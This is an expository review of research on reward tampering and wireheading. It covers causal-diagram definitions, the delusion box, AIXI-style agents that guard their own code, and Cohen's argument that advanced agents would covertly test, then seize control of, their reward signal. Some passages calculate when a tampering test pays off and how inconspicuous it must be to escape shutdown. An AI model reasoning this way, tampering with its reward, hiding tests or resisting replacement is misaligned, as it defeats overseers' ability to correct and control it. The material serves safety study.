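To tamper, the agent has to walk to a tile and push an extra object. Suppose this takes $k$ steps, and an agent that visited the user instead would receive a reward of 1 on each of the run's $n$ steps. Tampering then yields a total reward of $2(n-k)$ rather than $n$, so the agent gains more reward by tampering only if the run is longer than $2k$ steps. If the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would have no incentive to tamper, even though the diagram would still contain the path through the parameters.

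The two tiles are a reward function only because the designers interpret them as one. The same moves on the same grid could be the intended solution to a puzzle in which switches set the value of rocks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition depends on this interpretation and on the conditions the designers had in mind.

### Changing what the reward function observes

Even if the agent cannot touch the reward function, it may be able to affect its input. In a second model, the reward function receives only an observation $O_t$, and the parameter $\Theta^O_t$ describes how that observation depends on the state:

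$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t)$$

The intended path now runs through the observation, and so does the unintended one:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

Input tampering is a change in the relation between state and observation that goes beyond the range the designers intended. Some change is normal, as when a robot turns its head and its camera shows a different part of the room. A self-driving car would be tampering with its input if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination and then stopped driving. The extreme case is a "delusion box", which gives an agent complete control over what its reward function observes.

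In the matching version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it. Its reward depends on how many diamonds its latest observation shows in the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the observation and another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, so Everitt and colleagues compare them to pictures taped to a camera lens. Adding a fifth fake removes them all. The agent can get the most reward without moving any real diamonds, by returning to the fake-diamond tile until all four visible tiles show a diamond and then walking to the goal area.

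Covering the lens has a cost if the agent uses the same camera. In this model, the agent and the reward function share one observation, so the diagram also includes the path

$$O_t \to A_t \to R_{t+1},$$

by which an observation affects later reward through the agent's next action. With fake diamonds covering its view, the agent cannot see what is really on those tiles. If it needs that information to earn more reward, it has some reason to keep the sensor accurate. In the grid this reason is too weak to prevent tampering, since an agent that knows the layout can walk to the goal area without looking and needs no information once it is there.

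The risk of blinding itself no longer deters an agent from tampering if the reward function has a separate sensor. Suppose a warehouse robot steers by a camera on its head, but its reward comes from a ceiling camera. The robot could cover the ceiling camera and still see where it was going.

Tampering with the reward function is also easier to test for than tampering with the relation between the world and the observation. A reward function takes a string of bits as input, so a tester can run it on any string and check the output. Testing the relation between the world and the observation in the same way would require putting the world into arbitrary states, which nobody can do.

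### Gaming and tampering

An agent can also earn unintended reward without altering the reward process, which is called gaming. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) traces gaming and tampering to the failure of different assumptions. Gaming is possible when feedback is inaccurate, meaning the scoring rule does not capture what the designers want, while tampering is possible when feedback is insecure, meaning the agent can influence it.

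Researchers give the example of an AI system that manages an economy and receives a reward based on unemployment, inflation and other statistics. Even a long list of statistics is likely to omit something important, and an agent that sacrifices it to improve the listed statistics is gaming the reward. An agent that influences the surveys to lower measured unemployment is tampering. The designers could reduce gaming with a better list, but the agent could still tamper with the surveys used to produce the statistics.

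The apricot set-up allows both, depending on what the agent changes:

| What the agent does | What it changes in the reward process | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a convincing plaster apricot on the plate | Nothing | Gaming |
| Tapes a photograph of an apricot over the lens | How the image depends on the plate | Input tampering |
| Tapes the button down | How the button depends on the plate | Input tampering |
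| Persuades the designers to reprogram the reward to suit it | The feedback that shapes the reward function | Feedback tampering |
| Rewrites the program so that it always returns 1 | The reward function | Reward-function tampering |
| Writes a 1 directly into memory | The reward function's output | Reward-function tampering |

Taping the button down looks like an attack on the reward itself, but the reward function, which only reads the button, still works correctly.

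*Clarifying wireheading terminology* separates the last two rows of the table and reserves the word "wireheading" for direct tampering with the signal that enters the learning algorithm. Kumar and colleagues argue that changing the reward function is equivalent to changing its output at every step, provided the agent receives the same feedback in both cases. Their simulator, REALab, has a physical version of these two kinds of tampering. It stores a reward as the distance between a base block and an offset block, and the agent can push both. Each new reward places the offset block relative to the base block's original position. Pushing the offset block therefore causes an error only until the next reward, while pushing the base block makes every later reading wrong.

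Other researchers draw the boundaries differently. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the subset of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement process. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what models learn to exploit during training and "specification gaming" for what they do after release, a distinction based on timing rather than mechanism. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour. It separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment, but describes its categories as "somewhat overlapping".

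Everitt and colleagues are not fully consistent about gaming: they exclude it from reward tampering, but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which false input causes the reward function to give the wrong reward. The term is clearer if it covers only cases where the agent leaves the reward process intact, because a better scoring rule can fix those.

To classify an unclear case, it helps to draw the causal chain and find where the agent intervenes. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model for making a function run faster, and the model overwrites the timer so that it always reads zero. This is input tampering, because the timer, like a camera, comes between the running program and the reward function. It can look like gaming because the developer asked for a low number and got one. Someone who considered the timer part of the reward function would call it reward-function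 tampering, but it would still be tampering. If the model instead moved most of the computation to before the timer started, it would be gaming, because the timer would still measure correctly.

A picture held in front of a camera is harder to classify, because the camera still records whatever is in front of it, and so the relation between the image and the full state of the room has not changed. Everitt and colleagues cover this case by defining input tampering in terms of how the observation relates to the task-relevant features. If the picture is of an apricot, the camera's image shows an apricot whether or not there is one on the plate, so the picture counts as input tampering.

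Now suppose the agent gradually moves the picture away from the lens until it leans against the plate, then swaps it for a plaster apricot. Putting the picture at the lens was tampering, but putting the plaster apricot on the plate is gaming, because the observer mistakes it for fruit. There is no obvious point at which one became the other. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* mentions a real case that falls somewhere in between, in which a robotic gripper learned to position itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object.

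The essay *Defining AI wireheading* finds the same kind of continuum in a hypothetical AI system rewarded for raising air pressure. Taking control of the world's barometers would be wireheading, and so would building a small dome around each one and pumping in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would not be wireheading, although it would be a disastrous way to meet the goal. But the domes could grow and merge until one covered the planet, so some cases must be ambiguous.

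The essay proposes testing whether the agent manipulates a measurement channel that is narrow compared with what it is meant to measure. This test handles the clear cases well. It also makes the answer depend on the designers' goal, since an agent that controls the barometers has done nothing wrong if the designers only wanted high readings.

Knowing where an agent intervened does not show whether it was trying to tamper. In REALab, Kumar and colleagues can measure the corruption exactly, as the difference between the value written to the blocks and the value the agent reads. But they say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to preserve the conditions for accurate feedback. An agent exploring at random, for example, can knock a block out of place. They recommend measuring both the corruption and the agent's task performance,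 and comparing them with those of a baseline agent.

A recommender that changes its users' moods is also a difficult case because the user is both the person the system should serve and the source of its reward. If the designers want it to provide useful content, then putting people in a mood to click more on the same content alters the reward process, and Everitt and colleagues would count it as tampering. If the designers want it to cheer people up, mood is the intended target. Almost any post affects the reader's mood a little, so the designers also have to decide how much influence is acceptable.

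It is unknown how much of this happens in practice. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, define manipulation as intentional and covert influence, and say it is unclear whether current recommenders are manipulative. The evidence on political opinions is somewhat better. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues noted that most large experiments had found that recommendation algorithms affect polarisation fairly mildly, with some reporting an increase and others a decrease.

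## An optimal agent that can rewrite its own inputs

A causal diagram can rule out a motive for tampering, but it cannot prove that a motive exists. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied an idealised agent that always makes the best choice its evidence allows, to find out what it would do with full control over its input. They argue that if such an agent maximises reward, it will overwrite its input to show the highest possible reward, and that its main remaining concern will then be to keep its code intact.

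### AIXI and its variants

Ring and Orseau based their agent on AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI treats every computer program that could be producing its observations as a possible environment. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. After each observation, AIXI discards the programs that would have produced something else. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the programs that remain. No computer could carry out this calculation, so AIXI can't be built. Ring and Orseau use it anyway because only an uncomputable agent is certain to find the best strategy, and they want to know the limits that computable agents approach.

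Their own agent is more general. A utility function $u$ assigns a value between 0 and 1 to any history $h$ of actions and observations, a horizon function $w$ sets how much each future step counts, and $\rho$ is the agent's probability distribution over environments. The value of a history is

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a}\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao).$$

The first term is the utility at the current step. The second is the value of the best next action $a$, averaged over the observations $o$ that might follow, with later values calculated the same way. For a reward-maximising agent, $u$ is the latest reward, and each step up to a fixed horizon counts equally. AIXI is the special case in which $\rho$ favours short programs. Hibbard (2011) observes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments about self-delusion apply to any $\rho$.

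### When the delusion box pays

The delusion box, the extreme case of input tampering, lets the agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. If the rest of the world (the "inner environment") produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t),$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the agent supplies as part of its action. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. AIXI needs no new machinery to deal with this, because a world that contains a delusion box is just one more computable environment. The agent does not know in advance that part of its action programs a box, so it has to learn this from experience.

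Let $P$ be the agent's probability that its environment contains a box, and let $r$ be the average reward it would get in such an environment without using the box. If the agent programs the box to return a reward of 1, it receives 1 at every step if the box exists, and at least 0 if it doesn't. The average reward from trying the box is therefore at least $P$. If the agent leaves the box alone, it receives $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so its average reward is at most $Pr + (1-P)$. Trying the box is certainly better once

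$$P > Pr + (1-P), \qquad\text{which rearranges to}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

This bound is conservative, because it makes the least favourable assumption about the box in both cases. It assumes that trying a box that doesn't exist earns nothing, and that an agent in a world without a box would otherwise earn a perfect 1 at every step. Suppose instead that ordinary behaviour earns $r$ in either world, while a failed attempt still earns nothing. Then the agent gains by trying the box as soon as $P$ exceeds $r$:

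| Average reward without the box | Ring and Orseau's bound on $P$ | Bound if ordinary behaviour earns $r$ in either world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

If a failed attempt costs nothing at all, any probability above zero is enough, provided $r$ is below 1.

Ring and Orseau's result is that the agent uses a box if it is confident enough that it has one. The weak point is their assumption that the agent has already explored enough to make $P$ as high as the argument needs, which is not certain even for AIXI. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that AIXI explores only as far as its prior makes exploration look worthwhile, and may stop too early. For example, an agent that earns 0.9 from ordinary work might never try the action that would reveal the box.

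This agent can use the box and still perceive the world, because the reward is only one part of its observation. It can overwrite the reward and leave the rest unchanged, much like the warehouse robot that covers the ceiling camera and still steers by its own camera. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and perceive the world as well as before.

### Goals, predictions and knowledge

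One might think that the problem is the reward channel, and that an agent with a built-in goal would be safe. Ring and Orseau therefore consider three more agents, which differ from the reward-maximising agent only in their utility and horizon functions:

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? | What it still observes of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | A high reward | Yes, to set the reward to 1 | Everything except the true reward, and in some cases that too |
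| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy its goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations | Little or nothing while the box is on |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable | Little or nothing while the box is on |
| Knowledge-seeking | A history it considered improbable | Not consistently | The real environment |

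The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 only once, when its observations pass some test. Each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the goal is to see an apricot on the plate. Fetching an apricot takes four steps, while faking the sight of one with the box takes one step. Success through the box is worth at least $P \times 2^{-1}$, and fetching the apricot is worth at most $2^{-4}$, so the agent gains by using the box if $P$ exceeds $2^{-3}$, or 0.125. If fetching also took only one step, $P$ would have to exceed 1, and the argument would no longer show that the agent gains by using the box.

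Delay gives this agent a reason to prefer the box, but the box works only because the goal is defined on observations. An apricot and a fake image of one give the test the same input, so they get the same result. A more demanding test, such as one that also requires the right weight and smell, doesn't help, because those readings also reach the agent as observations and the box can supply them. Hibbard proposes defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead.

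The prediction-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A predictor that initially gives the true environment probability $p$ makes roughly $-\log_2 p$ mistakes before it settles on that environment, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining probability. If the true environment starts at $2^{-1000}$, the agent might make about 1,000 mistakes before identifying it. The environments with a delusion box are together more probable than any one of them. If their combined probability is $2^{-20}$, about 20 mistakes are enough to learn that a box exists. The agent can then have the box output the same symbol forever and predict it perfectly.

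The knowledge-seeking agent tries to reach the history it considered least probable, because that history rules out the most candidate environments. The box's output comes from a program the agent wrote, so it cannot help the agent distinguish between environments that contain a box. The agent can learn more from the inner environment, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not keep using the box. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

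That resistance depends on the box being unable to produce real randomness, as Hibbard points out. Ring and Orseau's agent looks for improbable observations, but they model environments as deterministic programs, which produce no true noise. The software demo *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a test of this weakness to noise, in which agents on a ten-by-ten grid start next to a tile that emits random symbols. Two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent that look for improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise. A third kind, which values how much an observation changes its beliefs, ignored the noise and explored normally.

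Even without this weakness, a knowledge-seeking agent would be of limited use to designers who want apricots or cured patients. It does what its utility function specifies, but few people want an agent whose only aim is to learn.

### An agent that can lose its code

So far, nothing in the environment can harm the agent, and AIXI assumes that nothing ever can. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that no event in the world can overwrite its policy. Ring and Orseau's second model partly removes this assumption. It stores the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and change the code, although an infinitely fast computer outside the world still runs it.

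They compare the reward-maximising agent with a "survival agent", which receives a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that the optimal versions of the two are equivalent under two special conditions:

- The code can only ever be the original or a "simpleton" program, which always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.
- The agent's observations have room for everything the inner environment produces, including the true reward, so altering the reward costs the agent no information.

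An optimal agent with its original code sets the reward to 1. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, and since both agents look equally far ahead, they maximise the same quantity.

Such an agent already receives the maximum reward at each step, so it can increase its total only by making sure that nothing replaces its code, which requires it to keep watching the world. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne later made a related argument about agents that secure their reward signal against people. The survival agent's caution can also limit what it learns. Once it thinks an action is likely enough to delete its code, it may never try that action again, and so never find out whether the danger was real.

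The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice, because using the box hides the dangers from them. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, before turning the box on. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs intact code, but survival alone isn't enough, since it can survive without learning anything.

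The equivalence depends on what happens after the agent loses its code. If the replacement program left the box set to 1, the rewards would continue and the original agent would have no reason to protect itself. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar dependence in a model where death means receiving no further observations. For a reward maximiser, this has the same value as a reward of 0 forever. They proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, but seeks it if they are always negative. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but here it can make a self-preserving agent suicidal. Ring and Orseau's rewards run from 0 to 1, so a permanent 0 is the worst possible outcome.

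Martin and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a learning agent would behave like an optimal one. AIXI can never observe its own death, so each time it survives a danger, it becomes more confident that there was no danger. It might therefore protect itself less carefully than an agent that knows the true risks.

Ring and Orseau are open about how much they have proved. They call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", and Hibbard describes the arguments about the box as formally written but incomplete as proofs. The steps differ in strength:

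- The bounds for the reward-maximising and goal-seeking agents follow by algebra, once we grant that the agent has become confident enough that a box exists.
- The case for the prediction-seeking agent relies on an approximate count of mistakes.
- The knowledge-seeking result covers only an agent that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau say they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.
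- The survival equivalence follows from the special conditions for an agent that knows its environment. Its extension to learning agents and to the real world is a conjecture.

### Later formal work

Some later results avoid the question of how the agent discovers the box by assuming that the option is always available. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* includes a proof for an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 and an action that yields 1 in every state. Suppose ordinary work earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ per step. Repeating the wireheading action is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, where γ is the discount rate. An agent that does ordinary work for one step, even if it receives 1 forever afterwards, gets at most

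$$r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - (1 - r_{\text{task}}),$$

so every step of ordinary work costs it at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. The proof is complete, but its assumptions do most of the work: the action must be free, always available and perfectly effective.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's total reward with any continuous utility function on histories. Continuous means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. The paper proves that an optimal policy then exists. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose a button works only once, and pressing it at step $t$ gives a utility of $1 - 1/t$. Waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best. This version of AIXI doesn't need a reward, but its utility still depends only on the agent's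 actions and perceptions, so a delusion box can still supply the perceptions that score well. The designers could penalise the actions that program the box, but they would have to know in advance which actions those were.

The agent's beliefs about unfamiliar actions can also change the result. Ebtekar and Cohen studied a version of AIXI whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but that believes a large loss, $-L$, is also possible. An agent that has learned to expect high rewards has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. For example, suppose it gets a reward of 0.9 from ordinary work and expects an untried box to give 1 with probability $p$ and −99 otherwise. It will use the box only if $p$ exceeds 0.999. If it expected a failure to give 0 instead, the threshold would be 0.9.

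This agent also hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted value falls too low, and at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that it eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that its own reward-maximising actions are never the first to trigger an event that a short program could recognise from the agent's history. So if the mentors never tamper, the agent won't start any tampering that is this easy to recognise. The agent is still uncomputable, but the proofs show that even an ideal reward maximiser need not use every box it might have.

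In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) tried to define which agents are at risk of wireheading. They call an agent dualistic if its actions can affect only the state of the environment, and partially embedded if its actions can also affect its observations, rewards or beliefs. A partially embedded agent is "wirehead-vulnerable" if its set of policies differs from that of a dualistic agent in every environment except certain simple ones. It is "strongly wirehead-vulnerable" if the two sets have no policy in common, so that the agent always wireheads.

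These broad definitions compare sets of policies without requiring that tampering earn more reward. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions may include an agent that repairs a mistake in its own sensors. They also say it is unclear how to tell reliably whether an agent is vulnerable or strongly vulnerable.

### From ideal agents to real ones

The case for studying ideal agents is that capable systems may come to resemble them. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, argue that any intelligent agent has an incentive to reason more like a perfect Bayesian, since doing so helps it achieve its goals. They also warn against reading too much into results about ideal agents, because neural networks update their beliefs imperfectly. Ring and Orseau's argument applies to agents that plan, not to policies shaped only by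 past reward.

Majha and colleagues tested approximations of AIXI on grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20. One tile let the agent tamper by replacing the reward signal, the reward function, the observations or the rule that produces them, depending on the version of the experiment. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used the tile, while weaker planners sometimes missed it. In the reward-signal version, the tile gave a reward of about $10^{16}$ per step, far more than the agent could get otherwise, so the experiment shows whether a planner finds a vastly better option but doesn't show how it chooses between options of similar value.

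Real agents can also do worse than the theory predicts. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents in a small maze game one reward for finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching the goal, and another for relieving three artificial "needs" that grew over time. Some agents also had an action that instantly reset all their needs to zero. With or without this action, the second reward could never total more than 0.75 per episode, so an agent that failed to reach the goal could not earn more than that. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a way to reach the goal that earned more. When the reset action was available, the best plans found used it once or twice and still reached the goal.

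The agents did not learn this in training. Metoyer trained them with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy using past rewards. They learned to solve the maze reliably in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. They did not learn to tamper skillfully either, and their choices remained close to random. The comparison with the best plans is imperfect because Metoyer calculated those plans with the whole layout visible, while the agents saw only a small area around them.

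In this game, the agent could not tamper with the reward for reaching the goal, so even an optimal agent had a reason to do the task. Ring and Orseau's box can overwrite the whole reward, which removes that reason. Metoyer also penalized the agents for each use of the reset action. With a penalty of 0.01, they still solved only 3 of 20 runs, but with a penalty of 0.1 they solved all 20.

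## Why reward data cannot separate the signal from its cause

Ring and Orseau's agent uses the delusion box only once it is confident that it has one. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an agent can't tell from its past rewards what its reward depends on, so a capable agent would experiment and find that it can control its own reward. Their argument depends on several assumptions about how the agent reasons and what it can do, some of which are false for some kinds of agent.

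### Two models, one history of rewards

In their thought experiment, a magic box shows how good the world is, and the agent sees the box only through a camera. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect the reward.

Suppose the agent has done useful work for a while, and its rewards have risen from 0.5 to 0.6. It can explain them in at least two ways: a distal model, in which the reward is the number on the box, and a proximal model, in which the reward is the number the camera sees. Nothing has come between the box and the camera, so the two numbers have always matched, and both models fit every reward so far.

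More rewards of the same kind cannot settle the matter. By Bayes' rule, the agent's odds after any set of data are

$$\frac{P(\text{distal}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{proximal}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{distal})}{P(\text{proximal})}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{distal})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{proximal})}.$$

The last factor compares how well the two models predicted the rewards. As long as the box and the camera show the same number, the models make identical predictions, so the factor is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many rewards the agent receives.

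To learn more, the agent needs a step where the two numbers differ. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter suggest that the agent could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will then match the number on the paper, because it comes only from the camera image. Only the proximal model predicted this, so the last factor drops to zero.

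In any such experiment, the reward always follows the number the camera reads, because the box affects the reward only through the camera. The distal model therefore remains plausible only while that number matches the one on the box. The two could differ even by accident, for example if a reflection makes a 3 look like an 8. If the distal model assigns a 1% chance to such an error, one mismatch cuts its odds to about a hundredth of what they were, and three cut them to about a millionth.

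After the test, the agent aims for a high number in the camera image. The same thing happens with other sources of reward. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an agent rewarded when its camera detects a smiling person glues a photograph of a smile over the lens. The magic box already measures the right thing, so Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", which he thinks implies that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward correctly.

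An agent that stayed with the distal model would do good, because it could raise the number on the box only by improving the world. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen adds that even this agent might seek power to make sure things went well.

### The premises

Cohen defends each premise in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, where "X-risk" means a risk to humanity's existence. He also gives his subjective probability that each premise will fail for at least a certain share of agents. He means very advanced agents that plan for the long term, built by people who don't try to avoid the premises.

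| Premise | Cohen's credence that it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | 40% for at least 40% of agents, 5% for at least 90% |
| The agent does not find the distal model far likelier at the outset | 25% for at least 35% of agents, 3% for at least 90% |
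| The agent can test the two models cheaply | 30% for at least 30% of agents, 3% for at least 90% |
| Some way of taking secure control of the signal exists | 15% for at least 10% of agents |
| The agent would beat the people who try to stop it | 5% for at least 1% of agents |

The last two rows amount to one premise, that the agent can secure the signal if it tries, and the other rows explain why it would have a reason to try.

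Cohen chose these figures to be generous to sceptics, but they are his own judgments, not measurements. He estimated at most a 10% chance that every such agent would violate at least one premise. Together with his estimates for laws and other ways of preventing such agents, this left at least a 39% chance of an existential catastrophe. Most of the argument's uncertainty about the agents themselves comes from the second, third and fourth rows, which depend on how developers build an agent and what they let it do.

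### Forming hypotheses about reward

Cohen's main reason for the first premise is that some tasks can't be done well without forming good hypotheses. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To score well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to guess what earns points and test its guesses. Experience with earlier games helps, since a shiny yellow disc is probably a coin, but the agent usually still has something to learn about a new game. Cohen also argues that an agent could hardly do better than a human therapist unless it could form equally good hypotheses about what causes a patient's depression and what might relieve it.

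These examples support the premise for agents that must work out new tasks as they go. Cohen accepts that a narrowly trained policy may do its one task well without such reasoning. One example is the CoinRun agent, which kept running to the end of the level after its coin had moved. Cohen says it was not open-minded enough, because it should have tried the goal it found most plausible and then changed course based on the reward it received. An agent that receives no reward after training cannot do that, and he expects such agents to be of limited use in some settings.

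Forming good hypotheses about reward is also different from wanting reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, denies that trained agents generally aim at reward. Cohen replies that an agent is unlikely to collect reward far better than any person could unless it tries to.

### What a test is worth

Under the second premise, the agent gathers information when the benefit outweighs the reward it gives up to get it. Cohen gives two extreme cases. If one model is a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards matter, a test is a waste of time. If the models are about equally plausible, the agent will be acting for a long time, and a test would sacrifice little reward, the agent should run it.

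A simple calculation covers the cases in between. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left. If it leaves the camera alone, it earns 0.6 a step, or 60 in total. If the proximal model is true, it can earn 1 a step by controlling what the camera sees. A test takes one step, in which the agent earns nothing. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the proximal model. After the test it has 99 steps left, and it either controls the camera or goes back to its old work, depending on the result. Its expected total is

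$$99\,\bigl[p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0.6\bigr]=59.4+39.6\,p.$$

This is more than 60 once $p$ exceeds 0.6/39.6, or about 1.5%. At $p = 0.1$, the agent expects 63.4 with the test and 60 without it.

More generally, let $m$ be the number of steps left, $r$ the reward per step from ordinary work, and $c$ the number of steps a test takes. The test pays if

$$p>\frac{c\,r}{(m-c)(1-r)}.$$

For a one-step test, the thresholds are:

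| Steps left | Ordinary work pays 0.6 | Ordinary work pays 0.9 | Ordinary work pays 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 100 | 1.5% | 9.1% | Never pays |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.015% | 0.09% | 1.0% |

An agent with a long future will run a test even if it thinks the proximal model is very unlikely. An agent that cares about only a few steps, or that already earns nearly the maximum reward, has much less reason to test.

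The thresholds are this low because the agent can return to its old work if the test fails. If it had to choose once between ordinary work and the camera, $p$ would have to exceed 60%, as with a delusion box when a failed attempt earns nothing.

The calculation ignores the people watching, who may stop the agent, so a good test has to be inconspicuous as well as quick. Suppose they notice the test with probability $q$ and shut the agent down before it receives any more reward. The expected total is then multiplied by $1-q$. At $p = 0.1$, the test is worth running only if $q$ is below about 5%, and at $p = 0.5$ only if it is below about 24%.

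Cohen thinks a very capable agent could usually find a test that sacrifices little reward. He thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that none of the agent's possible actions would provide such a test. His argument is more convincing for a robot that moves freely around a building than for a program that can only move chess pieces.

Cohen also found that his original argument omitted the condition that a test must be possible. If the agent stops seeing its rewards, and knows this, the two models never again predict different observations. It is then rational to maximise the average of the two models' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. In the magic box example, the agent would put a 1 in front of the camera and also work to raise the number on the box. With $p = 0.1$, and if covering the camera took nothing away from that work, it would expect a reward of 0.64 per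 step instead of 0.6. So without a test, the agent may still tamper, but it also keeps a reason to pursue the target.

### When the intended cause seems far likelier

The third premise fails if the agent starts out nearly certain of the distal model. Cohen thinks this is true of a program that has only played chess. In the distal model, the world is a chessboard and reward comes from winning. The proximal model has to describe a planet with a computer on it, a simulated game on the computer, and a memory cell that records who won. This model is so much more complicated that a rational agent would spend no time on it. The program would also struggle to test which model is right, since it would have to send people some kind of message through its choice of pawn moves.

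The previous section's rule halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, so it can be used to estimate how much longer the proximal model must be before testing it is unprofitable. If the proximal model is $k$ bits longer and the two models are otherwise equally likely, its odds are 1 to $2^k$. With ordinary work at 0.6, a one-step test becomes unprofitable at about 6 extra bits when 100 steps are left, and at about 19 when a million are left. Doubling the number of steps left raises this threshold by only about one bit, so a large difference in complexity could deter even an agent with a very long future.

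The difference is not automatically this large for an agent that works in the real world. If its job requires it to understand cameras and computers, its model of the world already contains them, so specifying that reward depends on the camera instead of the box takes few extra bits. A general-purpose language model that plays chess through a command line differs from the chess program because it already has information about computers and files.

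Developers could try to keep capable agents in small simulated worlds. Cohen's essay mentions AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that finds faster ways to multiply matrices by searching a limited set of mathematical possibilities. Somebody had to recognise that solutions in this small world would be useful outside it. Cohen argues that a very advanced agent could identify such problems better than people can, and that developers would therefore have little incentive to confine it to a small world. He also expects developers to build many advanced agents on ready-made models of the real world.

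He adds that an agent that dismisses the proximal model out of hand would probably dismiss many other reasonable ideas too, and would be less competent as a result. This is the weaker part of his case, because a designer might be able to give an agent one strong bias about the source of its reward without making it dogmatic about everything else. Cohen does not rule out such a design, and says he would like people to study whether it is feasible.

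### Marking false rewards as invalid

One of the podcast's hosts suggested such a method. The designers could hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that the rewards it received then were not real.

Cohen asks how people would tell the agent. Suppose they press a button that marks the current reward as invalid, and the agent learns to disregard those rewards. The distal model does not change, but the proximal model becomes slightly longer, because reward is now the number the camera records as long as nobody presses the button. Both models fit the new data as well as they fitted the old. An agent that adopted the revised proximal model would have a reason to control the button as well as the camera.

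The designers could also replace the false rewards with correct ones. Whenever paper covers the lens, someone could read the box directly and type its number into the computer. This would refute the simple camera model, because the reward would match the box and not the paper. But the typed number also arrives in the computer, so the hypothesis that reward is whatever number arrives there still fits all the data. Reward data can never refute that hypothesis, because the data consist of the numbers that arrived.

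Cohen sees some promise in making the proximal model more complicated, perhaps so complicated that the agent doesn't consider it. The designers would need to create many exceptions that no short rule could summarise, while keeping the distal model as simple as before. Pressing the same button many more times would not achieve this, because a single exception covers every press.

### Goals that do not change with the evidence

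Another objection is that an agent may learn from experience how to reach its goal, but not learn the goal itself from experience. A monk may correctly predict that a drug would feel better than any meditation, and still refuse it because it would turn him away from what he cares about. Someone playing a new video game may watch the score to find out how the game works, but have no interest in points gained by cheating. Such an agent would learn from the paper test only that the camera can be fooled.

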